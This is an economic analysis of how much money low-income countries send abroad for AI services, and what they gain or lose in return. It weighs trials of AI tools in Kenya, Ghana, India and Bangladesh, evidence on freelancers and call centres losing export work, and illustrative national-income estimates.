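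Christopher Foster, Mark Graham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about East Africa in *Digital Control in Value Chains* (2018), from 264 interviews in the tea, tourism and outsourcing industries of Kenya and Rwanda. Better internet connections had brought small producers only slightly closer to world markets, and large foreign buyers and booking platforms set the data standards that producers had to meet. Some small firms found openings, though, in niche, local and regional markets. Interviews cannot measure income, but they help explain why the villages' new connections might not have raised it.

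### Rising commissions

Critics say that platforms charge little at first and raise their commissions once drivers depend on them. Bolt raised its commission in Kenya from 15% to 20% in 2019. Many drivers also depend on the income to make payments on their vehicles. In the IDinsight survey, 64% of respondents were renting their motorcycle or still paying off a loan for it, and most of them had skipped essentials such as food or rent to keep up the payments.

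However, a driver with a loan can still change apps. According to Adhvaryu, Atela and colleagues in *Platform Work* (2026), 41% of motorcycle drivers in Kenya use more than one app, against 10–12% in India and Indonesia. Uber had to cut its Kenyan rate after the protests, and its exits from four African countries in about a year suggest that it did not control the market. Zollman attributes much of the pressure on drivers' incomes to competition between the platforms, which pushed fares down. Low fares move income from Kenyan drivers to Kenyan passengers, so they are a problem of distribution within Kenya and do not add to the outflow.

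A platform's power over its drivers is clearer in its contracts. Uber's Kenyan terms put disputes under Dutch law until a regional competition authority investigated in 2025 and made the company switch to Kenyan law, TechCabal reports. A driver in Nairobi could hardly have pursued a claim for a few thousand shillings in Amsterdam. The terms of most AI subscriptions create the same difficulty for a customer in Kampala.

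### Payment systems that nobody profits from

India and Brazil have public payment platforms. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets customers of any bank pay customers of any other through a phone app. It belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned by Indian banks. The World Bank reports that UPI carried about 70% of India's digital payments by volume in fiscal year 2023–24. Brazil's central bank owns and runs Pix, which it launched in 2020.

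Since 2020 the Indian government has banned fees on ordinary UPI payments from a bank account, so shops receive the full price. Taxpayers and banks cover the cost, and the government paid banks and apps a subsidy of about 15 billion rupees for small payments in the fiscal year 2024–25. Brazil lets banks charge shops for Pix, but generally not individuals. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements put the average charge to shops at 0.22% of the sale in 2022, compared with about 1% for debit cards and 2.2% for credit cards.

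Not all of the money saved had been leaving Brazil. Most of a card fee goes to the shopper's bank, and a much smaller part goes to Visa or Mastercard. Pix therefore moved money mainly from Brazilian banks to Brazilian shops.

Public ownership did not keep foreign companies out. PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, and Google Pay together handled more than 80% of UPI payments in 2025. They spent heavily on cashback offers in the early years, when many banks' own apps were clumsy. Later rivals could not undercut them, because payments were already free. In 2020 the National Payments Corporation announced that no app could handle more than 30% of payments. Enforcing this limit would mean turning customers away, and the corporation has twice postponed the deadline, most recently to the end of 2026. Brazil's central bank instead required the larger banks to offer Pix in their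 own apps, where many Brazilians use it.

The foreign apps' share of UPI matters less than it seems, because shops pay them nothing for an ordinary payment. The apps earn money from loans, insurance, advertising and bill payments. PhonePe reported a loss for the year to March 2025, so it had no profit to send to Walmart. India could let foreigners run the apps because it had kept control of the price of payments.

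A poor country could not easily copy this for AI. A government can afford to make payments between banks free because moving each one costs almost nothing, but to offer free AI it would have to pay for the computing, mostly to foreign suppliers. The common standard does carry over. UPI users can change apps without changing banks. Similarly, many AI providers now accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a developer can often change models by editing a few lines of code.

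### Which of these is AI most like?

Buying AI directly is most like buying an advertisement from Google. No Ugandan does any of the work, and the 3–5% of a card payment that stays in the country is close to the estimates for app stores and advertising. More than half of ride-hailing revenue stays in the country, but only because the cars have to be there.

Local firms can raise the retained share by building services on top of foreign models, the indirect route in Donner's list. Suppose a Ugandan company sells the Kampala delivery firm an assistant that answers customers in Luganda and connects to the firm's order system. The company charges $100 a month, spends $30 on tokens and $10 on cloud computing, and uses the rest for wages, rent and profit. About 60% of the revenue then stays in the country, similar to the share for a taxi ride, compared with 13% when a reseller only adds a margin.

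Keeping a larger share of a payment in the country does not always mean less money leaves. If the delivery firm had been paying $100 for tokens and now pays $250 for a local service that uses the same tokens, 60% of its payment stays in Uganda, but $100 still goes abroad. Uganda gains if the extra $150 buys something worth at least that much to the delivery firm, and if the engineers would otherwise have earned less.

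Such companies are in a weaker position than taxi drivers, whose work Uber cannot do from abroad. Donner points out that Google and Meta can offer AI free because they own both the models and the apps, while smaller companies have to buy tokens. If token prices doubled, the Luganda assistant's foreign costs would rise from $40 to $70, leaving its maker $30 instead of $60 to pay everyone in Uganda. A foreign developer could also make its own chatbot good at Luganda. The maker's best protection is work that the model's developer is unlikely to do for a small market, such as connecting the assistant to Ugandan payment systems, training the staff who use it and sending someone to fix it when it breaks.

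## What do AI users in poor countries get for the money?

Whether a country gains from its AI payments depends mostly on B, the income that AI use creates in that country. The best evidence on B comes from randomised trials. Few have been run in poor countries, and all the trials described below took place in lower-middle-income countries.

The trials measure three kinds of benefit. Some tools raise the income of a farm or firm, and national accounts record the gain. Others let a clinic or ministry serve more people on the same budget. Statisticians usually value public services at what they cost, so GNI may not change even if many more patients see a doctor. Some tools help households in ways that no income account records, such as teaching a pregnant woman when to go to hospital.

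### A business adviser on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. Half could send unlimited questions to an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which replied on WhatsApp with three to five suggestions. The other half received links to standard business guides, which few people read.

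Over the next two months, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Profits and revenue rose by an estimated 3–4%, but the data are also consistent with anything from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 12%. Owners whose businesses had been performing below the median lost nearly 10%, while the others gained about 15%. The statistical evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain.

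The researchers first thought that struggling owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes instead that struggling and stronger owners got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. The World Bank reports that struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions that did not suit their business.

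The adviser cost "a few dollars" per person, compared with hundreds of dollars for ordinary business training. Otis and colleagues report in their online appendix that the AI wrote about 2,300 words for the average user. OpenAI then charged $30 per million tokens that GPT-4 read and $60 per million that it wrote, so the AI itself cost roughly 35 to 80 cents for the average user, depending on how much of the conversation the model reread each time.

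Owners without the AI adviser made about KSh 25,700 ($170) a month in profit, so a gain of 3–4% over two months is worth $11–15. That is $15–40 for each dollar spent on inference, and about $4 for each dollar of total cost if the "few dollars" of total cost were three. Given the uncertainty, each dollar of total cost could have brought anything from a $5 loss to a $14 gain.

Kenya as a whole may gain less than these owners did, because they may have taken customers from other businesses. Otis and colleagues found that participants' effects on one another could not explain the results, but most of the participants' competitors were outside the study.

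### Most firms use AI lightly

The World Bank's 2026 survey covers formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, plus the United States for comparison. About 20% of firms in the six developing countries had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% of American firms. In the six countries, 10% of firms used AI agents or had automated a process with AI, compared with 24% in the United States. Among firms with 20 or more workers, the figures were 14% and 42%. These gaps are hard to reconcile with the World Bank's statement that firms in developing countries have caught up with American ones.

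A firm counts as a chatbot user even if one employee occasionally asks a free chatbot to draft a letter. In Nigeria, 21% of the firms that keep mostly handwritten records use some form of AI, usually a chatbot. Such a firm cannot connect an agent to its order or stock records, because they are not digital.

Use in low-income economies is probably lighter still. None of the six countries surveyed is low-income, and the survey leaves out the smallest firms and informal ones. Yet almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people.

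Light use is worth less where wages are low. The World Bank cites a trial in 66 large firms where an AI assistant cut the time workers spent on email by 12%. Suppose an office worker in Kampala earns $200 a month and spends half an hour a day on email. A 12% cut would save her less than four minutes a day, worth about $1.50 a month, while a subscription costs $20. The same saving is worth about $38 a month to an American employer who pays $5,000 a month. The subscription has to save 10% of the Kampala worker's time to pay for itself, but only 0.4% of the American's.

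Heavier use can be worth more than a subscription costs. In another trial on the World Bank's list, customer-support agents produced 15% more with an AI assistant. For a worker on $200 a month, that is worth $30, or $1.50 for each dollar of a $20 subscription. For people who use AI only a little, metered access can also be far cheaper than a subscription. The Kenyan owners' tokens cost less than a dollar over two months, while subscriptions would have cost $40.

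### A maths tutor for $5

Rising Academies, a network of schools, built a maths tutor called Rori that pupils message on WhatsApp. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) randomly chose five of the network's schools in Ghana to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week, while six others carried on as usual. Between February and August 2023, pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test, and pupils without it improved by 2.1. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers consider roughly equal to an extra year of schooling.

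The measured gain probably overstates Rori's effect. Pupils with Rori spent an extra hour a week on maths, so some of the gain may come from practice rather than AI. Of the 637 pupils who took the first test, only 477 took the second. The published counts imply that about 30% dropped out in the Rori schools and 20% in the others, and the pupils who left had started with lower scores. The researchers randomised only 11 schools but analysed the results as if they had assigned each pupil separately, so one unusually good headteacher could account for much of the difference.

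Rori costs about $5 a year for each additional pupil, which covers the AI model, the phone and mobile data. Some of that goes to the local phone company. The $5 does not include the cost of building Rori or the time teachers spent supervising the sessions.

Nobody can observe these pupils' earnings yet, but at 5% interest, $5 spent on a 12-year-old who works from 18 to 58 pays off if she earns about 40 cents a year more. Rori could easily raise her earnings by more than that, even if most of the learning fades. However, the payment leaves Ghana now, and the extra income would start around 2029.

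### Forecasts for farmers

The best trial of long-range forecasts, in the Indian state of Telangana, did not test AI. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) gave farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about 40 days in advance, and compared them with farmers in 100 other villages. The forecast came from Germany's Potsdam Institute, which combines satellite data with "semi-empirical modeling", according to Global Issues' *India's Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024).

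With the forecasts, farmers who had expected the rains too late planted 21% more land, and those who had expected them too early planted 22% less. Food consumption per person rose by 7%. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that the comparison group consumed $13.22 of food per person over 30 days, so the gain was about 93 cents a month, or nearly $4 for a family of four. Profits showed no clear increase, partly because floods hit many of the villages that July.

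India used AI forecasts on a much larger scale in 2025, when its agriculture ministry texted them to 38 million farmers in 13 other states. The forecasts correctly predicted, three weeks ahead, that the monsoon would stall on its way north. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) puts the cost of the whole effort at about $0.027 per farmer, or about $1 million. Some of these weather models run on a desktop computer, and a single forecast serves every farmer in an area, so inference costs almost nothing per farmer and little money has to go abroad.

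No trial has measured how much the AI forecasts raised farmers' incomes. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes an experiment in the state of Odisha that compared voice calls plus texts with texts alone, so it cannot measure the value of a forecast compared with none. Four trials of other weather services found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. Even if only one farmer in ten gained $5 from India's AI forecasts and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 50 cents per farmer, about 19 times the cost.

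Farm advice by phone is also cheap. A randomised evaluation in Odisha found that a free voice service raised profits by $4.50–13 per farmer on average, and the World Bank puts its return at $9–15 per dollar spent. The service started in 2018 and added AI later, so these results are better evidence for cheap advice than for AI. A chatbot could cost more than recorded messages. The World Bank expects an AI conversation to cost less than $1, so ten a year could cost up to $10 per farmer, compared with about 15 cents for a year of the existing service.

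### Eye clinics and expectant mothers

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Bangladesh has few specialists who can detect the damage. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105 days at a clinic there to run with or without AI screening. On AI days, the software examined photographs of patients' eyes, and patients it cleared did not need to see the specialist. The specialist completed care for about 40% more patients per hour on those days, according to Orbis, the eye charity behind the trial.

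An increase of 40% means that each patient takes 29% less of the specialist's time. If that time costs the clinic $5 per patient, the AI saves about $1.40, so it lowers the clinic's costs only if the software costs less than that per exam. The software is a commercial product authorised in the United States, and a price set for American clinics could easily be higher. A clinic with a long queue might buy it anyway to treat more people. The trial measured how many patients the clinic handled but did not track how many kept their sight.

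In Kenya, the PROMPTS service answers new and expectant mothers' questions by text message in Swahili. The World Bank reports that in a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to it learned more and sought care more often. The trial tested the whole service, so it does not isolate the AI's effect. PROMPTS runs an adapted version of Meta's open-weight model Llama on its own server, so it pays no usage fee to a foreign developer. Its main benefit is better health, most of which will not appear in GNI.

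### Why ordinary users may gain less

Researchers tend to run trials where a tool has a good chance of working. Burlig and colleagues chose Telangana partly because the forecast is especially accurate there. The typical Kenyan participant was a 26-year-old college graduate who used Facebook, and the researchers sent regular reminders to use the adviser. Rising Academies' schools already shared a curriculum and lesson plans, and teachers were present when the phones failed.

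Conditions are often worse elsewhere. The World Bank (2026) reports that nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet. Even the largest AI models do far worse in African languages than in English or French. Accurate tools can also fail for ordinary reasons. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training images.

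Some of the largest reported gains come from studies without random assignment. The World Bank reports that users of Virtual Agronomist, an AI adviser available in Malawi, Rwanda, Uganda and four other African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of their neighbours. Such evidence from low-income economies is rare, but farmers chose whether to sign up, and those who did may already have been better farmers.

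### Which gains belong in a national estimate?

| | Total cost per user | Kind of benefit | Gain per dollar of total cost | Gain per dollar of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business adviser, Kenya | about $3 | Income | $4 (from −$5 to $14) | $15–40, but possibly negative |
| Maths tutor, Ghana | $5, excluding setup and teachers | Learning, perhaps later income | No income measured yet | Unknown |
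| AI monsoon forecasts, India | $0.027 | Income | $19, if one farmer in ten gains $5 | Very high, since one forecast serves many farmers |
| Eye screening, Bangladesh | Unknown | Cheaper public service | Positive only if an exam costs less than the time it saves | Unknown |

For payments by firms, a reasonable range for B is $0 to $4 per dollar paid, before subtracting the payment. The top of the range comes from the Kenyan trial, which does not rule out the bottom. A middle value of $1.50 matches the example of the customer-support worker who earns $200 a month. The Kampala delivery firm is an optimistic example because it saves $300 by paying $100, or $3 per dollar. For household subscriptions, B stays at zero.

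The evidence for forecasts and phone advice is strong enough to count their gains as income, but these gains should be listed separately because they hardly depend on AI payments. If governments in low-income economies sent forecasts to 20 million farmers who gained 50 cents each on average, the total gain would be $10 million a year. Even at ten times India's cost per farmer, the forecasts would cost about $5 million.

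The income estimate should exclude tutoring, eye screening and PROMPTS for now, because their trials did not measure effects on income. These services may still be worth more to people than the business adviser. If tutoring raises earnings, most of that gain will come in the 2030s and later.

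## Could AI cut what poor countries earn abroad?

When a foreign client replaces workers in a poor country with AI, the country loses export earnings (L in the formula for national income). Suppose a company in Chicago pays a transcriber in Kampala $500 a month through a freelance website, which keeps 10%. The company then ends the contract and buys a speech-recognition service for $15 a month. The $15 passes from one American company to another, while Uganda's export earnings fall by $450 a month. The former client saves $485 a month, so most of the transcriber's lost income goes to the client and very little to the AI developer.

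### American firms that dropped their freelancers

Ramp, an American company that handles card and invoice payments for other firms, has records of what they spend on both freelancers and AI. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used these records to follow firms that were paying freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

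To estimate how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance work, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them little. Among the heaviest users, AI spending rose 3 cents for each dollar that freelance spending fell. Among the next-heaviest users, it rose 30 cents. The 3-cent estimate may be slightly too low. Stevens also reports that the heaviest users' share of spending on freelance marketplaces fell by 15 percentage points while their share on AI rose by 0.8 points, which implies about 5 cents.

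The estimate probably overstates AI's effect. Stevens chose firms because they were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some would have finished their projects and stopped anyway. The heaviest users were already cutting back before ChatGPT appeared. His data also don't include what firms spent on staff and computers to run AI themselves, or where the freelancers lived. Many may have been American.

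### What happened on the freelance platforms

The first studies of freelance websites cover roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when models were much weaker than they are now. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month. Highly rated freelancers were affected too, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which also summarises two other studies. Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs, while experienced machine-learning programmers gained work and beginners lost it. Stevens puts the fall in demand for replaceable skills in that study at 20–50%. Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell 21% relative to postings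 for more manual jobs.

The newest data come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), in which Chin, Kala and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compare what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients post on Upwork. Content writing's share of Upwork postings fell by nearly a third, from 1.84% in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% a year later. Video and animation postings grew. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted the expected pattern, losing share if people often used ChatGPT for them and gaining share if they didn't. These are shares of postings on one website, so they can't show how much money freelancers lost in total, or in which countries.

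The most direct evidence on poorer countries comes from *Automation without Borders*, a set of slides by Betai and Chen (2026). Their data cover January 2022 to December 2024 on a large freelance marketplace where 91% of contracts cross a border. They had an OpenAI model score how well AI could perform each of about 2,700 skills, then compared how demand for high-scoring and low-scoring skills changed after ChatGPT's release. For a skill with an average score, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34%. They found no effect for workers in developed countries.

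The slides give the fall in the value of those contracts as both 43% and 53%. Converting the underlying estimate gives about 41%, so the 53% is probably a change in logarithms misread as a percentage. Workers who stayed on the platform got 37% fewer contracts, each worth 41% more, so their earnings fell by about 11%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of active workers fell by 35%, so people who stopped getting work bore most of the loss. The method assumes that AI didn't change demand for low-scoring skills. If clients moved some of their budgets to those skills, the true loss is smaller than the estimate.

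A study by Jingman Cao and Zhonglin Li offers only weak evidence against Betai and Chen's result. It compared native and non-native English speakers on Upwork, reasoning that ChatGPT helps people who write imperfect English. Earnings fell for both groups, but non-native speakers did 5.5% better than native speakers and won more clients in rich countries, according to Wong (2025), in *Levelling the playing field*. When Cao and Li repeated the test as if ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, they still found a 3.2% gain in earnings, so much of the gap was probably closing already. The non-native group also includes many people from richer countries, such as Germans and Poles, and the data end in October 2023.

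Better English may matter less if clients care less about who does the work. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that in the Upwork categories most exposed to AI, freelancers' skills and experience now predict client demand less well, and their hourly rates predict it better. Workers in poor countries can usually charge less than Americans, so they might win a larger share of this work, but at falling prices.

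### Call centres are still growing

Freelance websites are a small part of the trade. The Philippines' large industry of call centres and back offices for foreign companies should be one of the first to lose export income to AI, but so far it hasn't. The industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Employment grew by 3.7% that year.

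The industry did cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to at most 2.14 million. But the old target would have needed growth of 9.6% a year from 2025, which was out of reach at the current pace even if AI had no effect. The new one needs about 4%. The industry forecasts revenue of $43.3–50.5 billion in 2028, according to Quiambao (2026), *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*. That is growth of 2.7% to 8.1% a year, and the bottom of the range may be no faster than inflation. Clients may also be delaying expansion because American politicians want to bring call centres back to the US.

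Export income can hold steady even when hiring slows. If AI lets each agent handle 15% more calls, as in the customer-support trial, the same number of calls needs 13% fewer agents. For the 1.68 million Filipinos in contact centres, that would be about 220,000 fewer jobs. Export income then depends on the price per call. If clients still pay the same price, the Philippines earns as much as before, but more of the income becomes profit, some of it for foreign owners. If competition cuts the price by 13%, clients have to buy 15% more calls for export income to stay level.

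For *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, a World Bank case study, Bergman and Wang (2025) interviewed 40 exporting firms in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. Most firms said AI helped their workers and had so far displaced only a modest number, mainly junior and lower-skilled staff. Outsourcing firms have a reason to say this, and the Philippine industry association helped collect the data, but the employment figures are consistent with the firms' account.

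Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's payment records to the staff numbers of 21,559 American firms. Those that spent most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff over the next two years than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. This is more reassuring for workers in America than for those in Manila or Nairobi, because a firm may use AI to bring outsourced work back to its own staff, raising its headcount while a contractor abroad loses the job. The two Ramp studies are consistent with this explanation, but neither tests it.

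### Freelancers and data labellers in Africa

Evidence from Africa is thin. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, scored tasks in writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software work for how far AI could automate, replace or improve them. The scores implied large changes in how people work in all four fields but smaller threats to their income, partly because AI speeds up freelancers' unpaid work. If AI halved the 15 hours a week that a Nairobi freelancer might spend looking and bidding for jobs, the time saved would raise her income only if she found paid work to fill it. Latif also surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them, and they reported growing competition. The survey is too small to measure lost income, and it could easily have missed people who had already given up freelancing.

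*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes a similar problem, which it calls the "adoption bind": freelancers use the same tools that clients could use instead of hiring them. If every transcriber used AI to do twice as much work and clients needed no more transcription, the price would fall by about half. Each transcriber would also be paying for a subscription, so the country would spend more on AI while earning less from exports.

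Data labelling, in which people tag images or rate text to train AI models, is an export that AI created. *The problem with annotation* (2023), by Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli, describes how French companies buy it from firms in Madagascar. In Kenya, workers hired to label text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour, Time magazine reported in 2023. At $2 an hour, a full-time labeller earns about $4,000 a year, so around 1,100 of them would earn as much as the average low-income economy pays for AI on the middle estimate. But the work is insecure. The labelling platform Remotasks shut down in Kenya at short notice in 2024, and better models can do more of the simple labelling.

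### Money sent home by migrants

AI could also reduce the money migrants send home if they lose work to it abroad. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tried to measure which countries depend on this money. They started from an index by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, which scores how much of each occupation's work AI could automate. ILO researchers asked 1,640 Polish workers to rate a sample of tasks, had experts adjust the ratings, and trained a model to predict ratings for the remaining tasks.

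Murugan and colleagues then averaged the occupation scores for each of 141 countries, weighted by how many people work in each occupation. If 80% of a country's workers have jobs that score 0.1 and the rest have jobs that score 0.5, its score is 0.18. Burundi, where most people farm, has the lowest score, 0.14, and Luxembourg has the highest, 0.37. The share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the differences between countries' scores.

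For countries that receive a lot of remittances, they also counted the scores of the countries the money comes from. Of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10% of GDP, 18 then scored as more exposed. Tajikistan rose from 0.222 to 0.300, because remittances equal 48% of its GDP and most come from Russia, which scores 0.298. The size of the increase depends on how the scores are weighted. Weighting Tajikistan's own jobs and its remittances by the income they bring in would give a score of about 0.25.

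The method makes a rise in nearly every country almost inevitable, because migrants mostly move to richer countries, which have more office jobs and therefore higher exposure scores. But those scores cover the jobs of everyone in the host country, and migrants often do different work. The Ugandan nurse in Chicago is much harder to replace with AI than an American bookkeeper, yet the bookkeeper's job also counts towards Uganda's exposure. Migrants in building or cleaning would lose work only if AI weakened the wider economy.

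Murugan and colleagues say that exposure marks where AI could change work, for better or worse, so it doesn't imply a loss. If AI makes host countries richer, migrants may earn more and send more home. But a 1% fall in remittances to sub-Saharan Africa would cost the region $560 million a year, five times the middle estimate of what all low-income economies pay for AI.

### How much do low-income economies have to lose?

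Low-income economies export little of the work that AI threatens. Online freelancers are concentrated in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to UNDP's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025). None of these countries is low-income. Bergman and Wang note that many low-income countries lack the foundations to sell digital services on a large scale. In Mozambique, only 5% of workers have office or professional jobs.

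For the Philippines, losing export income is clearly a larger risk than paying for AI. A 1.5% fall in outsourcing revenue would cost the country more than $582 million a year, Quach and Huang's highest estimate of what Filipinos pay for ChatGPT.

No source gives a comparable export figure for the low-income group, so the table assumes that these economies earn 0.05% to 0.4% of GDP from call centres, online freelancing and similar work. The high case uses roughly the loss that Betai and Chen found on the freelance marketplace, and the low case is close to what the Philippines has experienced so far.

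| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of exposed services per year | $300 million | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Share lost to AI | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Export earnings lost per year | $6 million | $120 million | $960 million |
| AI payments, from the earlier estimate | $16 million | $110 million | $450 million |

In the middle case, lost exports cost about as much as AI payments. The loss of income would be somewhat smaller than the loss of export revenue, partly because foreign owners already took some of that revenue.

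The table leaves out export industries that AI might keep from starting. The Philippines' exports of digitally delivered services grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). Countries such as Uganda and Rwanda hope to follow. If AI kept low-income economies from building an industry worth even 1% of their present GDP, they would miss out on $6 billion a year in export earnings, more than 50 times what they now pay for AI. Some might not have built such an industry even without AI, because they lack reliable power, fast internet and enough graduates.

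## How large could the net transfer become?

Low-income economies pay so little for AI today that the net transfer cannot be large unless they also lose export work to AI. The transfer could grow a good deal if they come to use AI as richer countries do. The calculation below estimates how much it could grow for an imaginary economy. It is illustrative, since no published source contains it and several of its inputs are judgements.

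The economy has a GDP of $20 billion, close to Madagascar's. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) projects output of $621 a person in Madagascar in 2026, and the country has about 32 million people, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026* (2026).

The imaginary economy pays for AI at one of three levels:

- 0.02% of GDP, or $4 million a year, about what low-income economies pay now
- 0.5% of GDP, or $100 million
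- 2% of GDP, or $400 million

The closest published figures come from Quach and Huang, who compare payments to OpenAI with digital imports rather than GDP. Dividing those payments by GDP gives roughly 0.03–0.04% for Cambodia, 0.01% for Myanmar and less than 0.01% for Laos, all lower-middle-income countries, and about 0.1% for the Philippines. The world spends around $150 billion a year on AI, or 0.12% of its output. Relative to GDP, the $100 million level (0.5%) is about four times that average, and the $400 million level (2%) about sixteen times. If Cambodia's payments doubled every year while its GDP stayed the same, they would reach 0.5% of GDP in under five years and 2% in under seven.

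Cheaper AI could slow that growth or speed it up. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models a developing economy that imports AI, finds that the import bill is more likely to grow where AI easily replaces workers.

### One case worked through

Suppose residents pay $100 million a year and 20% of it stays in the country, as when a shop buys Google advertising through a local agency. Then $80 million leaves, which is 0.4% of GDP. For the country to break even, AI use has to add $80 million of income at home, or 80 cents for each dollar paid.

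Households might pay half of the $100 million. At $20 a month, that is about 210,000 subscribers, fewer than one person in a hundred. About 4,200 firms and offices spending $1,000 a month each could pay the other half. If firms get back $1.50 for each dollar they spend, the middle value from the trials, their $50 million brings in $75 million. National accounts record no gain from the household payments. The country ends up $5 million short, or 0.025% of GDP.

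This result depends heavily on counting household payments as a pure loss. If we exclude household payments, the country is $35 million better off, because firms send $40 million abroad and gain $75 million. But some of what firms gain may come from local rivals and former employees. If a third of the $75 million comes from them, and household payments count in full, the country loses $30 million.

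### The other cases

The table shows how much money leaves in each case. The 60% column is close to the share retained from a ride through a foreign app, and the 75% column is close to the share retained from M-Pesa in Kenya. The last column adds the high estimate of export earnings lost to AI, 0.16% of GDP or $32 million.

| AI payments | 20% stays | 60% stays | 75% stays | 20% stays, plus lost exports |
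|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $3 million | $1.6 million | $1 million | $35 million |
| $100 million | $80 million | $40 million | $25 million | $112 million |
| $400 million | $320 million | $160 million | $100 million | $352 million |
| Income AI must add per dollar paid | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.25 | $0.88 to $8.80 |

The 20% column is the most realistic for a country that buys foreign AI with some local help. Quach and Huang cite an estimate that imports could meet up to 78% of AI demand in net-importing countries, which would leave at least 22% for domestic suppliers. If everyone paid foreign developers by card, 3–5% of the spending would stay in the country, and about $96 million of the $100 million would leave.

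A country can reach the 60% column by building local services on foreign models. But customers then also pay for the local work, so the amount that goes abroad may not fall.

Lost exports matter most where AI payments are small. A country that pays $4 million for AI and loses $32 million of exports would need $8.80 of new income for each dollar it spends on AI, more than twice the top of the range from the trials. It would struggle to earn that much by using AI better at today's scale. If it lost $4 million of exports, the middle estimate, it would need $1.80 for each dollar.

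The next table shows how national income changes when a country keeps 20% of the payment and loses no exports. A return of 75 cents matches the worked case, in which households make half of the payments.

| Income AI adds per dollar paid | Payments of $4 million | Payments of $100 million | Payments of $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$3 million | −$80 million | −$320 million |
| $0.75 | −$0.2 million | −$5 million | −$20 million |
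| $1.50 | +$3 million | +$70 million | +$280 million |

The gain of $280 million requires AI to add $600 million in total, or 3% of GDP. That is a lot, but the IMF estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP by nearly 4% over a decade if governments fix the gaps in power, internet access and data infrastructure (Paul 2026, *AI can lift sub-Saharan Africa's GDP by 4% if key barriers addressed*). Returns may also fall as spending grows, because firms usually start with the most profitable uses.

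### Beside aid, debt and fuel

Madagascar's figures allow a rough comparison with other flows of money:

- **Aid.** Bertelsmann Stiftung gives aid of $40.20 a person, which comes to about $1.3 billion a year. The country lost aid worth about 1% of GDP in 2025, according to an IMF statement carried by Newstrends, or $200 million in an economy of this size.
- **Remittances.** In Mien and Butail (2026), in *Financing for Low-Income Countries*, remittances cover 28% of the external deficits of poor African countries, and aid grants and loans cover 44%. Applying that ratio to $1.3 billion of aid gives about $800 million of remittances. Fees at 5% would come to $40 million.
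- **Fuel.** The IMF's figures imply that Madagascar imports about $6 billion of goods and services a year. If three quarters of that is goods and 15% of the goods are fuel, fuel costs about $700 million.
- **Debt service.** The poorest countries paid 1.8% of GNI to service their governments' foreign debts in 2021, according to World Bank figures that Trends MENA republished, and the World Bank expected a 35% increase in 2022. That makes $360–490 million here.

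| Annual flow in a $20 billion economy | Amount |
|---|---|
| Aid received | $1.3 billion |
| Remittances received | $800 million |
| Fuel imports | $700 million |
| Debt service | $360–490 million |
| AI payments that leave, largest case | $320 million |
| Aid lost in one year, as in Madagascar | $200 million |
| AI payments that leave, worked case | $80 million |
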